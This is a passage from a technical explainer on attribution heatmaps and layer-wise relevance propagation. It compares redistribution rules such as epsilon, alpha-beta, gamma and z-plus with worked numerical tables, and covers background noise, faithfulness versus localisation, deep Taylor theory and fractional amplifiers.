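# Amplifying Relevance in Attribution Heatmaps: Background Noise and Faithfulness

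## What does an attribution heatmap show, and what counts as noise in it?

An attribution heatmap shows how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a neural network. If an image classifier outputs "boat", the heatmap gives every pixel a score and a colour, typically red for pixels that raised the boat score and blue for pixels that lowered it. An attribution method calculates these scores from a trained network without changing it. Dozens of these methods exist, and many colour the sky, the shore and the corners of the picture as well as the boat.

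People check models by eye, and specks of colour across the background of a heatmap make it hard to see what the model responded to. One way to clean the map is to favour strong or positive scores over weak or negative ones. The cleaned map may mislead, however, because some of those specks can mark evidence that the model used.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

A typical image classifier is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the activations $x_i$ of the neurons below it (in the first layer, the pixel values), multiplies each by a learned weight $w_{ij}$, and adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, $b_j$. It then applies an activation function. The common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative sums with zero:

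$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, meaning the amount it adds to or subtracts from the sum. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. VGG-16, an older network still used to test attribution methods, has 16 layers and 138 million weights.

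A single-layer model is easy to explain because its output is a sum of terms $x_i w_i$, each of which is one pixel's contribution. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this breakdown with sensitivity analysis, which scores a pixel by how strongly a small change in it would move the output. For a linear classifier that score is $|w_i|$ or $w_i^2$, whatever the pixel's value. In the paper's photograph of a scooter, the sensitivity map highlights the empty street. The map is correct about the effect of changes, since painting a motorbike-like shape onto the street would raise the scooter score, but the empty street is not what made the network output "scooter".

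### Passing the score backwards

In a deep network the pixels and the output are many layers apart, and the contributions are only available one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed working backwards. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation or LRP, starts with the output score and treats it as an amount to share out. This amount is called relevance. The output neuron splits its relevance among the neurons that feed it, each of those adds up the shares it receives and splits the total again, and so on down to the pixels. No step creates or destroys relevance:

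$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

This property, called conservation, doesn't guarantee a correct map. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which a linear classifier's score is divided among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so when the score is positive, pixels that lowered it appear to have raised it. Many different maps conserve the same total, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

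That something is the redistribution rule. The basic rule (also called the z-rule or LRP-0) splits relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Here $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share of relevance that neuron $j$ passes down to neuron $i$. A contribution with the opposite sign to the sum receives relevance with the opposite sign to $R_j$. A share $b_j / z_j$ goes to the bias, so the pixel scores usually add up to the output only approximately.

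### When contributions nearly cancel

The trouble with the basic rule is the division by $z_j$. Consider a neuron with two inputs and no bias, which feeds the output through a weight of 1, so that its relevance equals its activation. Three versions of it show what goes wrong:

| Contributions | Activation and relevance | Shares under the basic rule | Shares under the epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
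| +5 and −1 | 4 | +5 and −1 | +4.88 and −0.98 |
| +5 and −4.9 | 0.1 | +5 and −4.9 | +2.5 and −2.45 |
| +5 and −5.1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, the neuron adds only 0.1 to the output but passes down scores of +5 and −4.9. These sum to 0.1, so conservation holds, but their absolute values total 99 times the neuron's contribution. In the third row, a slight change in the input switches the neuron off, and both large scores disappear.

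Bach and colleagues warn that these shares can become unbounded as $z_j$ approaches zero. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) shows that in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, $R_j$ shrinks along with $z_j$, so the shares settle at a finite size determined by the cancelling contributions. This is why the basic-rule column in the first two rows just repeats the contributions. The shares grow without bound only if $R_j$ stays large while $z_j$ shrinks. With $R_j$ fixed at 1, for example, the neuron in the second row would pass down +50 and −49.

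The epsilon rule, also from Bach and colleagues, adds a small stabiliser ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

In the table, the stabiliser absorbs about 2% of the relevance from the neuron with mostly positive input and half from the neuron whose inputs nearly cancel. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this effect as sparsification, because relevance goes to zero where the net contribution is weak. The epsilon rule therefore already cleans the heatmap mildly, on the assumption that nearly balanced neurons are not worth showing. The alpha-beta rule, another remedy from the 2015 paper, normalises positive and negative contributions separately.

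One awkward neuron would not matter, but VGG-16 has 13.6 million ReLU units. Gibaru and Nyiri ran the basic rule on it for 200 photographs. Half of the relevance in the resulting maps was negative, and the sign alternated from pixel to pixel. The positive and negative pixel scores cancelled so much that 92% of the output score ended up on the biases. They also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. This switched 176 ReLU units on or off in the median photograph and changed the basic-rule map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for the z-plus rule, a version of the alpha-beta rule that ignores negative contributions.

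Gibaru and Nyiri prove that in a network of ReLU and max-pooling units, the basic-rule map equals each pixel's value times the gradient, the exact rate at which the output changes with that pixel. The map is accurate for infinitesimal changes but a poor guide to larger ones, because in deep networks the gradient varies erratically between nearly identical inputs. Samek, Arras and colleagues call this effect shattered gradients. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) cites measurements in which this noise grows with depth.

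### Three causes of background relevance

Background relevance is relevance that falls outside the labelled object, whether or not the model uses that region. It can arise in three different ways.

Colour in the background may come from the attribution method itself. The speckle of the basic rule is one example, if the reader uses the map to see which regions matter. A simpler example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which explained a classifier built on small image patches. No weights linked a patch's features to its individual pixels, so the paper spread each patch's relevance evenly over the patch. A patch that straddles the edge of a boat will then colour some of the sky, even if nothing in the sky affected the output.

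The model may really use the background. The same classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared in the bottom or bottom-left of about 20% of the horse pictures in its dataset. Anyone would label the watermark as background, but the relevance assigned to it was correct.

The background may instead supply real contributions that nearly cancel. Suppose that in the second row of the table the +5 comes from grass and the −4.9 from a fence. Erasing both lowers the neuron's activation only from 0.1 to 0, but erasing just the fence raises it to 5. A heatmap that shows both contributions reflects what entered the sum, even though their joint effect is close to zero. Whether they count as noise depends on whether one is asking about the whole background or about its parts.

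These three cases can look the same in the heatmap. It holds one number per pixel, which depends on both the redistribution rule and the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap can't be interpreted without them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

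Calling a patch of background relevance "noise" predicts that the model's output would stay much the same without whatever is in that patch. This has to be tested by changing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for the watermark. When they erased it from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and the relevance in that corner vanished while the rest of the map stayed the same. When they pasted the watermark into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Filtering out that corner as noise would therefore have removed the most important part of the map. A neural network trained for the same task did not react when the watermark was erased.

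*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that tests of this kind give the model images unlike its training data, so a change in the output may partly reflect how unusual the edited image is. Pasting the watermark into the car picture helps with this problem, because an unusual edit could plausibly make a classifier miss a horse but seems much less likely to make it detect one in a picture of a car.

### Faithfulness and localisation

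There are two ways to grade a heatmap, and they ask for different things.

Faithfulness is how well the heatmap matches the model's actual dependence on its input. Researchers estimate it by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. Pixel flipping, for instance, removes pixels in order of relevance. Localisation measures how well the heatmap matches a mask or box that a human drew around the object. One common measure is relevance mass accuracy, the share of relevance that lies inside the mask. Another is the pointing game, which only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside the mask.

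Localisation is popular because the masks already exist, whereas nobody has a ground-truth record of what a network relied on. It works as a substitute for faithfulness as long as the model relies on the object.

The boat class in the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues shows what happens otherwise. Their patch-based classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local image features and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. It did fairly well on boats, with an average precision of 70.9% against 77.2% for the neural network, but its positive relevance lay mostly on the water at the bottom of the picture. Boats below the horizon often got negative relevance, apparently because they hid the water. A person standing in front of the water also got negative relevance. The Fisher vector model classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the neural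 network's map still showed positive evidence along the wreck's outline.

For this Fisher vector model, a faithful map has red water and a blue hull, so it localises the ship terribly, and a map with a neat red hull would be false despite its excellent localisation. The evidence about the water is somewhat weaker than the evidence about the watermark because it rests on heatmaps and one telling failure rather than on an erasure test. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the neural network had far less of its relevance outside the object boxes than the Fisher vector model did, but they used the alpha-beta rule for the network and other rules for the Fisher vector model, so some of the gap may come from the rules.

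Newer classifiers can also rely on the surroundings, and for objects other than boats. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a widely used set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heatmap concentrated on the tumour would look reassuring even if the model had learned this shortcut.

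Methods that score well on faithfulness often score well on localisation too. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), LRP was among the best methods on both when the maps covered the input pixels. However, some methods that explained the network's final layer had high faithfulness and poor localisation.

The experiments by Gibaru and Nyiri show a mismatch in the other direction, with the basic rule performing passably on localisation but poorly on faithfulness. On pet photographs, it placed 74% of its absolute relevance inside the animal, compared with 58% for a random map and 82% for the z-plus rule. To test faithfulness, they blurred square patches in a separate set of photographs, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two output curves. The z-plus rule scored 0.431 and a random map −0.001. The basic rule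 scored 0.053, partly because its positive and negative scores largely cancel within each patch.

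## How do the alpha-beta rules change where relevance goes?

The basic rule makes speckled maps because a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel passes down scores much larger than its own relevance. The alpha-beta rule prevents this by keeping positive and negative contributions apart. It divides each positive contribution by the sum of the positive ones and each negative contribution by the sum of the negative ones, so no denominator is a small difference between two large numbers. Write $z_{ij}^+$ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then

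$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, and each sums to 1 over the inputs. The positive contributions therefore receive $\alpha R_j$ together, the negative ones receive $-\beta R_j$, and the total is $R_j$. Bach and colleagues proposed the rule as a stabiliser that, unlike the epsilon rule, doesn't leak relevance.

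The sign in front of β differs from paper to paper. Bach and colleagues used a plus sign, required α + β = 1, and made heatmaps of photographs with α = 2 and β = −1. Samek and colleagues use the minus sign shown above, so for them the same setting is α = 2, β = 1. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, drop α and write the two weights as 1 + β and −β, which makes it clear that the rule has only one free parameter. The 2015 form also allowed α = β = 1/2, which Bach and colleagues use to illustrate conservation. That setting would give a positive score to inputs that lowered the output of an active neuron with positive relevance. Later papers exclude it by requiring β to be zero or more.

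Two settings are common. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions receive no relevance. If the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, this is the z-plus rule. Samek and colleagues note that Excitation Backprop, a method another group published in 2016, uses the same redistribution rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, negative scores stay in the map. Samek and colleagues recommend this setting for the appearance of its maps, citing "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" across many networks.

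### One neuron under four rules

For example, a neuron with no bias and relevance 2 might receive contributions of +6, +2, −5 and −1. These sum to 2, the same as the neuron's relevance, so the basic rule gives each input relevance equal to its contribution. The z-plus rule splits the 2 units between the positive inputs in the ratio 6 to 2. With α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule splits 4 units between the positive inputs in that same ratio, and −2 units between the negative inputs in the ratio 5 to 1.

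The gamma rule, which dates from 2019, sits between the basic rule and the z-plus rule. It adds γ times the positive contributions before normalising:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k \left(z_{kj} + \gamma z_{kj}^+\right)}\, R_j$$

At γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows, the extra positive terms outweigh all the others, and the shares approach those of the z-plus rule. At γ = 1 the example's contributions become 12, 4, −5 and −1, which sum to 10, so each input receives 2/10 of its adjusted contribution.

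| Rule | Input +6 | Input +2 | Input −5 | Input −1 | Total size, ignoring signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −5 | −1 | 14 |
| Z-plus (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 3 | 1 | −1.67 | −0.33 | 6 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | 4.4 |

Every row sums to 2, so all four rules conserve relevance here, and in every row the first input gets three times as much as the second. Within one neuron, none of these rules changes the order of the positive inputs, and none changes the order of the negative inputs except by setting them all to zero. The rules differ in how much relevance the negative group gets relative to the positive group, and in how much this neuron contributes compared with the other neurons that send relevance to the same pixels. The last column measures that contribution. A pixel's final score is a sum over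 many neurons, so changing which neurons contribute most can move the bright spots in the map even though the ratios among the positive inputs within each neuron stay the same.

### Cancellation decides what gets damped

Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the size of the sum of its negative ones. An active ReLU neuron without a bias has P greater than N. The basic rule passes down scores whose sizes add up to

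$$\frac{P+N}{P-N}$$

times the neuron's relevance, which is 14/2 = 7 for the example. Under the alpha-beta rule the multiplier is α + β, or 1 + 2β, whatever P and N are, as long as neither is zero. Under the gamma rule it is the basic rule's expression with P replaced by (1 + γ)P.

| N as a fraction of P | Basic | Gamma, γ = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 | Z-plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 3 | 1 |
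| 0.5 | 3 | 1.67 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 2.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 2.92 | 3 | 1 |

Compared with the basic rule, α = 2, β = 1 damps a neuron if N is more than half of P and amplifies it if N is less than half. For other values of β, the crossover is at N/P = β/(1 + β).

Two neurons from the earlier table show that the rule can either weaken or strengthen background relevance. The neuron with contributions +5 and −4.9 has a relevance of 0.1, and α = 2, β = 1 turns its shares into +0.2 and −0.1. If the contributions came from grass and a fence behind the object, both would nearly vanish from the map. The neuron with contributions +5 and −1 has a relevance of 4, and its shares become +8 and −4. If the +5 came from a boat's hull and the −1 from the shore, the shore would be four times as blue as under the basic rule. The rule doesn't distinguish background from object, so it removes background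 relevance only to the extent that the background happens to feed neurons whose contributions nearly cancel.

An input with a very small negative contribution can receive a large negative relevance. A neuron with contributions +5 and −0.001 has a relevance of 4.999, and α = 2, β = 1 gives the second input −4.999, because that input is the entire negative group. If there are no negative contributions, the second fraction becomes 0/0. If the code adds a small stabiliser to each denominator, that fraction is zero, the positive inputs receive $2R_j$, and the neuron passes down twice the relevance it received. The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only for neurons with both positive and negative contributions.

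Positive evidence has the most weight relative to negative evidence at α = 1, the smallest setting, and a larger α reduces this advantage. Since α − β has to stay at 1, raising α by 1 also raises β by 1, and the positive and negative totals grow by the same amount. The ratio of negative to positive relevance leaving a neuron is β/(1 + β), which is 0 at α = 1, one half at α = 2, two thirds at α = 3, and close to 1 for very large α.

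Bach and colleagues used this ratio to explain why their heatmaps with β = 1 (−1 in their notation) were mostly positive. They thought it reasonable to keep the negative total below the positive total, because a ReLU neuron fires only when its input is positive. Binder, Montavon and colleagues say that β controls how much inhibition enters the map, and report that β = 1 gives sharper heatmaps. This is probably because negative shares can offset positive ones. When β = 1, a pixel that supports some neurons and inhibits others can end up near zero, whereas under the z-plus rule its shares can only add up.

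### Setting beta separately for each neuron

A fixed β applies one ratio of negative to positive evidence to every neuron. If β may vary, one choice gives back the basic rule exactly:

$$\beta = \frac{N}{P-N}, \qquad 1+\beta = \frac{P}{P-N}$$

With these weights, the P in the numerator of α cancels the P that normalises the positive contributions, and the N in the numerator of β cancels the N that normalises the negative ones, so every share becomes $z_{ij}/(P-N)$ times $R_j$. For the worked neuron, β = 6/2 = 3 and α = 4, which gives 6, 2, −5 and −1 again. Setting α = 2, β = 1 gives every neuron the weights that the basic rule would use for a neuron with N equal to half of P.

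Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, used an adaptive β of this kind in their faithfulness experiments. They reasoned that β/(1 + β), the ratio of negative to positive relevance, should match the ratio N/P in the neuron's actual input. Solving that equation gives β = N/(P − N), but their printed formula gives N/(P + N), which for the worked neuron is 0.43 instead of 3. The error is in the denominator, which subtracts the signed sum of the negative contributions, −N, from P when it should add it. Reading that sum as the size N doesn't fix the formula, because β would then be negative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) repeated the formula unchanged in the supplement to the published version.

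This looks like a mistake in the write-up. The experiments capped β at 3, but the printed formula, N/(P + N), can never exceed 1, so the cap would have had no effect. With the correct formula, the cap takes effect when N exceeds three quarters of P. If the code used the correct formula, the adaptive rule is the same as the basic rule for neurons up to that threshold and uses α = 4, β = 3 for the rest. No neuron without a bias could then pass down more than 7 times its relevance.

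That is more selective than a fixed β because it leaves neurons with little cancellation unchanged. The gamma rule instead damps every neuron that has inputs of both signs, slightly when N is small and strongly when N is close to P. For any γ above zero, its multiplier stays below (2 + γ)/γ, which is 3 at γ = 1.

### The deep Taylor argument for the z-plus rule

The z-plus rule throws away every negative contribution, and someone who wants to know what the model did may reasonably ask why that is allowed. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, gave the best-known answer. The idea is to explain a neuron by comparing its actual input with a reference input, called a root point, at which the neuron is just about to switch off. Above that threshold a ReLU neuron is linear, so its activation equals the sum of the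 changes in its contributions between the root point $\tilde{x}$ and the actual input:

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Each term in the sum is one input's share. There are many ways to switch a neuron off, however, and each gives different shares.

The z-plus rule comes from shrinking all positively contributing inputs by the same proportion and keeping the others fixed. In the worked neuron, the positive contributions have to fall by a quarter, from 8 to 6, to balance the negative ones. This takes +6 to +4.5 and +2 to +1.5, and the drops of 1.5 and 0.5 are the z-plus shares. The negative inputs don't change, so they receive no relevance. The basic rule comes from shrinking all the inputs to zero. The gamma rule at γ = 1 comes from shrinking the positive inputs twice as fast as the negative ones, until the contributions balance at +3.6, +1.2, −4 and −0.8.

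Inputs from a ReLU layer can't be negative, so a root point with negative inputs is less believable. The z-plus root point has no negative inputs. For α = 2, β = 1 the worked neuron also has an acceptable root point, with contributions +3, +1, −3.33 and −0.67. But for the neuron with contributions +5 and −1, the shares of +8 and −4 imply a root point with contributions −3 and +3, which would require both input activations to be negative. A little algebra shows that this happens for exactly those neurons that the alpha-beta rule amplifies, so for a single neuron the root-point argument accounts for the rule only where it damps.

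Samek and colleagues outline how to extend the argument to a deep network by also assuming that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, $R_j = x_j c_j$. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights, so the same decomposition applies. After one z-plus step, the relevance in the layer below again has the form $x_i c_i$, with $c_i$ positive. They argue that $c_i$ is approximately constant because $x_i$ affects it only weakly, through two nested sums. With β above zero, $c_i$ can turn negative, and then the argument can't be repeated for the next layer down.

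Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, dispute that this works even for the z-plus rule. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region but can change completely across a boundary. A first-order Taylor expansion is guaranteed to be accurate only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, and $c_j$ can at best be constant within such a region. They prove that going layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, which leaves very little room around any one input.

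They then show that the theory gives poor guidance even if the root points are in the right place. If the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. With a root point at zero, this gives the same noisy map as the basic rule, although deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to be steadier than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, as they do for the z-plus rule, their rate of change enters the formula. The theory barely restricts that rate, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any heatmap.

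Sixt and Landgraf calculated the root points for a small random network with three layers of ten neurons each. They compared the gradient at 1,000 random inputs with the gradient at the corresponding root points. For every rule they tried, including the z-plus, gamma and basic rules, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay in a different region. Some even produced the same network output as the input, so comparing the two points could not explain that output. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee. The test can also miss root points that lie in a different region, because points in separate regions can have equal gradients.

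The critique means that Taylor's theorem can't justify a z-plus map of a deep network. The single-neuron calculation still holds, and the critique doesn't show that z-plus maps are wrong. Sixt and Landgraf also found no principled way to choose between rules; later guidance on LRP advises users to look at the properties of the layers and ask people which explanations they find understandable. Users therefore have to test a given model to find out whether ignoring negative contributions is safe for it.

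### How the effect builds up over many layers

Relevance passes through the rule once per layer, so small differences between settings can compound. Under the z-plus rule, a positive output score produces no negative relevance at any layer. Even a pixel that counted strongly against the class can't appear blue, and the absolute values of the pixel scores never add up to more than the output score.

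When β is above zero, relevance can change sign at each layer. In the worked neuron, the input with contribution −5 receives −1.67. If that input is itself a neuron with inputs of both signs, α = 2, β = 1 gives a total of −3.33 to the inputs that excited it and +1.67 to those that inhibited it. The positive score is reasonable, because inhibiting a neuron that counted against the class helped the class. But the total size of the relevance has grown from 1.67 to 5.

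Binder and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on averages of LRP maps, calculated how far this can go. They took the output score as 1 and asked how large and how small a single value in the map could get after n layers. For β above zero, the gap between the two limits is at most

$$2^{\,n-1}\,(1+2\beta)\,(1+\beta)^{\,n-1}$$

and for β = 0 it is 1. With β = 1 the limit is 12 after two layers and 768 after five. After 16 layers, the depth of VGG-16, it is about 3.2 billion.

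The limit on an alpha-beta map does not depend on the network's weights. The corresponding limit for the gradient is a product of the sizes of the weight matrices, so large weights can inflate a gradient map. The paper connects this independence to earlier findings that LRP maps change little when a network's upper layers are randomised.

These upper bounds are loose. The multiplier of 1 + 2β per neuron already gives a tighter bound of $(1+2\beta)^n$, which is 43 million for β = 1 and 16 layers. The looseness comes from a step in the full proof, which Binder and colleagues included in the supplement to the 2026 version. At each layer, the proof replaces a factor of β² with (1 + β)², which is four times as large when β = 1. Even the tighter bound assumes that the positive and negative shares arriving at a neuron never cancel, but in a real network they constantly do.

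The gamma rule has a similar bound, but only if N is less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times P at every neuron with some positive input. Active ReLU neurons without biases satisfy this condition for any γ above 1, but biases and other activation functions can break it, so the bound is not fully independent of the weights. The bound is also loose, because as γ goes to infinity the rule turns into the z-plus rule, whose range is 1, while the bound only falls to $2^{n-1}$, which is 32,768 for 16 layers.

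Measurements from the 2025 paper give some idea of how large the effect is in practice. Binder and colleagues made altered copies of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by adding noise or changing the colours, then averaged each photograph's heatmaps over two separate sets of copies. The distance between the two averages shows how unsteady a method is. Their results imply that maps with β = 1 varied about 3 times as much as maps with β = 0 on EfficientNet-V2-S, 6 times on ResNet-50, and 7 times on Swin-V2-Tiny, a small transformer. These ratios don't measure the range directly, but they are far below what the bounds allow. For 50 plain layers, even the lower ceiling is about $7 \times 10^{23}$.

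Part of that difference is scale, since maps with β = 1 contain larger numbers, but a gap remained after the researchers rescaled each averaged map to the same overall size. On ResNet-50 with 25 noisy copies per set, squared-gradient maps varied 2.2 times as much as maps with β = 0, but no more than maps with β = 1. With 100 copies per set, squared-gradient maps varied only 1.3 times as much as maps with β = 1. So on this network, including negative evidence again removed most of the steadiness gained with the z-plus rule. The 2026 supplement reports that faithfulness also falls if β is too high or γ is too low.

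### The alpha-beta family as a game

Deep Taylor decomposition gave a reason for the z-plus rule but left the rest of the alpha-beta family as an open problem. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe the whole family mathematically. They build on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), who showed that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game.

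In the new version of the game, a token starts at the output neuron and moves down through the network. If it reaches an inactive neuron, the game ends. At an active neuron, the token moves at random to either the positive or the negative contributions, and if it moves to the negative ones, the turn passes to the other player. The player whose turn it is then chooses the next input. Larger contributions give a larger reward, but the player also gets a bonus for being unpredictable, so always picking the largest contribution is not the best strategy.

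An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. When the bonus has its standard weight (temperature 1), the equilibrium strategy is to pick each input with a probability proportional to its contribution. At the neuron in the worked example, a token on the positive side goes to the +6 input three times out of four and to the +2 input otherwise. On the negative side, it goes to the −5 input five times out of six. The alpha-beta rule uses the same fractions.

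The heatmap comes from how often the token arrives at each pixel with the first player to move, minus how often it arrives with the second player to move. Each positive step has weight α and each negative step has weight β. Two negative steps return the turn to the first player, so suppressing an opponent counts as support. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks this count, multiplied by the output score, equals the alpha-beta map.

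The players' strategies are the same for every α and β, because the two parameters only set how much each path counts. The theorem therefore applies to both α = 1, β = 0 and α = 2, β = 1, and gives no reason to prefer either.

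## What do fractional filters and amplifiers do to relevance signals?

The alpha-beta rules change how a neuron divides its relevance. Fractional filters and amplifiers then rescale the relevance values themselves. They compare the magnitude of each value with the largest magnitude in the map, and treat values above a chosen fraction of that maximum differently from the rest, regardless of their sign or position in the image.

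*Enhancing the Extraction of Interpretable Information for Ischemic Stroke Imaging* (Tjoa, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced two filters that weaken strong relevance. The amplifier, which strengthens it, comes from *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network* (2020) by Erico Tjoa and Cuntai Guan, who also worked on the earlier paper.

Let $N$ be the largest absolute value in the map and $t$ the threshold fraction, a number between 0 and 1. (Tjoa and Guan write it as α, but it has nothing to do with the α of the alpha-beta rule.) The pass filter keeps small values and deletes large ones:

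$$P_t(R_i) = \begin{cases} R_i & \text{if } |R_i| \le tN \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The clamp filter caps the large values instead:

$$C_t(R_i) = \begin{cases} R_i & \text{if } |R_i| \le tN \\ tN \cdot \mathrm{sign}(R_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fractional amplifier multiplies them by a factor $A$ greater than 1:

$$G_t(R_i) = \begin{cases} A\,R_i & \text{if } |R_i| \ge tN \\ R_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

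A 0.4-pass filter keeps values up to 40% of the maximum and deletes stronger ones. A version with two cut-offs keeps only the values between them.

This example uses a map with the values 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold fraction of 0.5 and $A = 2$. Plotting software usually divides a map by its maximum before colouring it, so the last column shows what a reader would see.

| Transform | Values | Values divided by the new maximum |
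| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Pass filter | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1.0, 0.33 |
| Clamp filter | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Amplifier | 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.15, 0.05 |

The amplifier doesn't touch the two weak values. They fade only because the maximum has doubled and the colour scale has stretched with it. On a finished map, doubling the strong values looks exactly the same as halving the weak ones. In this example the weak values' share of the total falls from 20% to 11%. More generally, if the values above the threshold hold a share $s$ of the total size, the amplifier raises that share to

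$$\frac{As}{As + 1 - s}$$

With a very large $A$, only the values above the threshold stay visible.

Fractional filters and amplifiers don't take into account where the background is. If the 0.6 came from the sky behind a boat, the sky would stay at 60% of the maximum while the weaker parts of the hull faded. The amplifier also exaggerates small differences near the threshold. With a maximum of 1, a value of 0.49 stays at 0.49, but a value of 0.50 becomes 1.0.

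The four values do keep their order, so a faithfulness test that uses only the order of the pixels can't detect the change.

### Why it matters where the amplifier sits

The discussion so far assumes that the filter or amplifier is applied to a finished heatmap. Tjoa and colleagues instead apply their filters between layers during the backward pass, so each layer redistributes relevance that a filter has already altered. The amplifier paper also describes its method as a layer-wise correction. Correcting relevance between layers is a different operation from correcting a finished heatmap, even with the same formula and threshold.

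Suppose three hidden neurons have relevance 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. The strong neuron passes 0.7 to pixel 1 and 0.3 to pixel 3, and the two weaker neurons pass all their relevance to pixel 2. The table compares an amplifier applied to the finished map with one applied to the hidden layer, both with $t = 0.5$ and $A = 2$.

| | No amplifier | Amplifier on the finished map | Amplifier on the hidden layer |
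| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Pixel 2 is the most relevant pixel in the original map and remains so if the amplifier is applied to the finished map. If the amplifier is applied to the hidden layer, pixel 1 overtakes it, because pixel 2 got its relevance from two moderately relevant neurons, neither of which reached the threshold. An amplifier inside the network therefore favours pixels that feed one strong neuron over pixels that feed several weaker ones, even if the weaker neurons contribute more relevance in total.

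The effect also compounds across layers. With $A = 2$, relevance that stays above the threshold through ten layers gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, over relevance that never reaches it. Real networks mix amplified and unamplified relevance at every layer, so the ratio between pixels will usually be much smaller, but a mild setting can still have a strong effect.

Both totals for the amplifier in the table are wrong in the sense that they no longer match the relevance that came in. Binder and colleagues write an LRP map as a product of matrices, one per layer, and define conservation as the condition that every column of every matrix sums to 1. An amplifier inserts another matrix $D$ at each layer, which has $A$ or 1 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

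$$R^{(l)} = D^{(l)} M^{(l)} R^{(l+1)}$$

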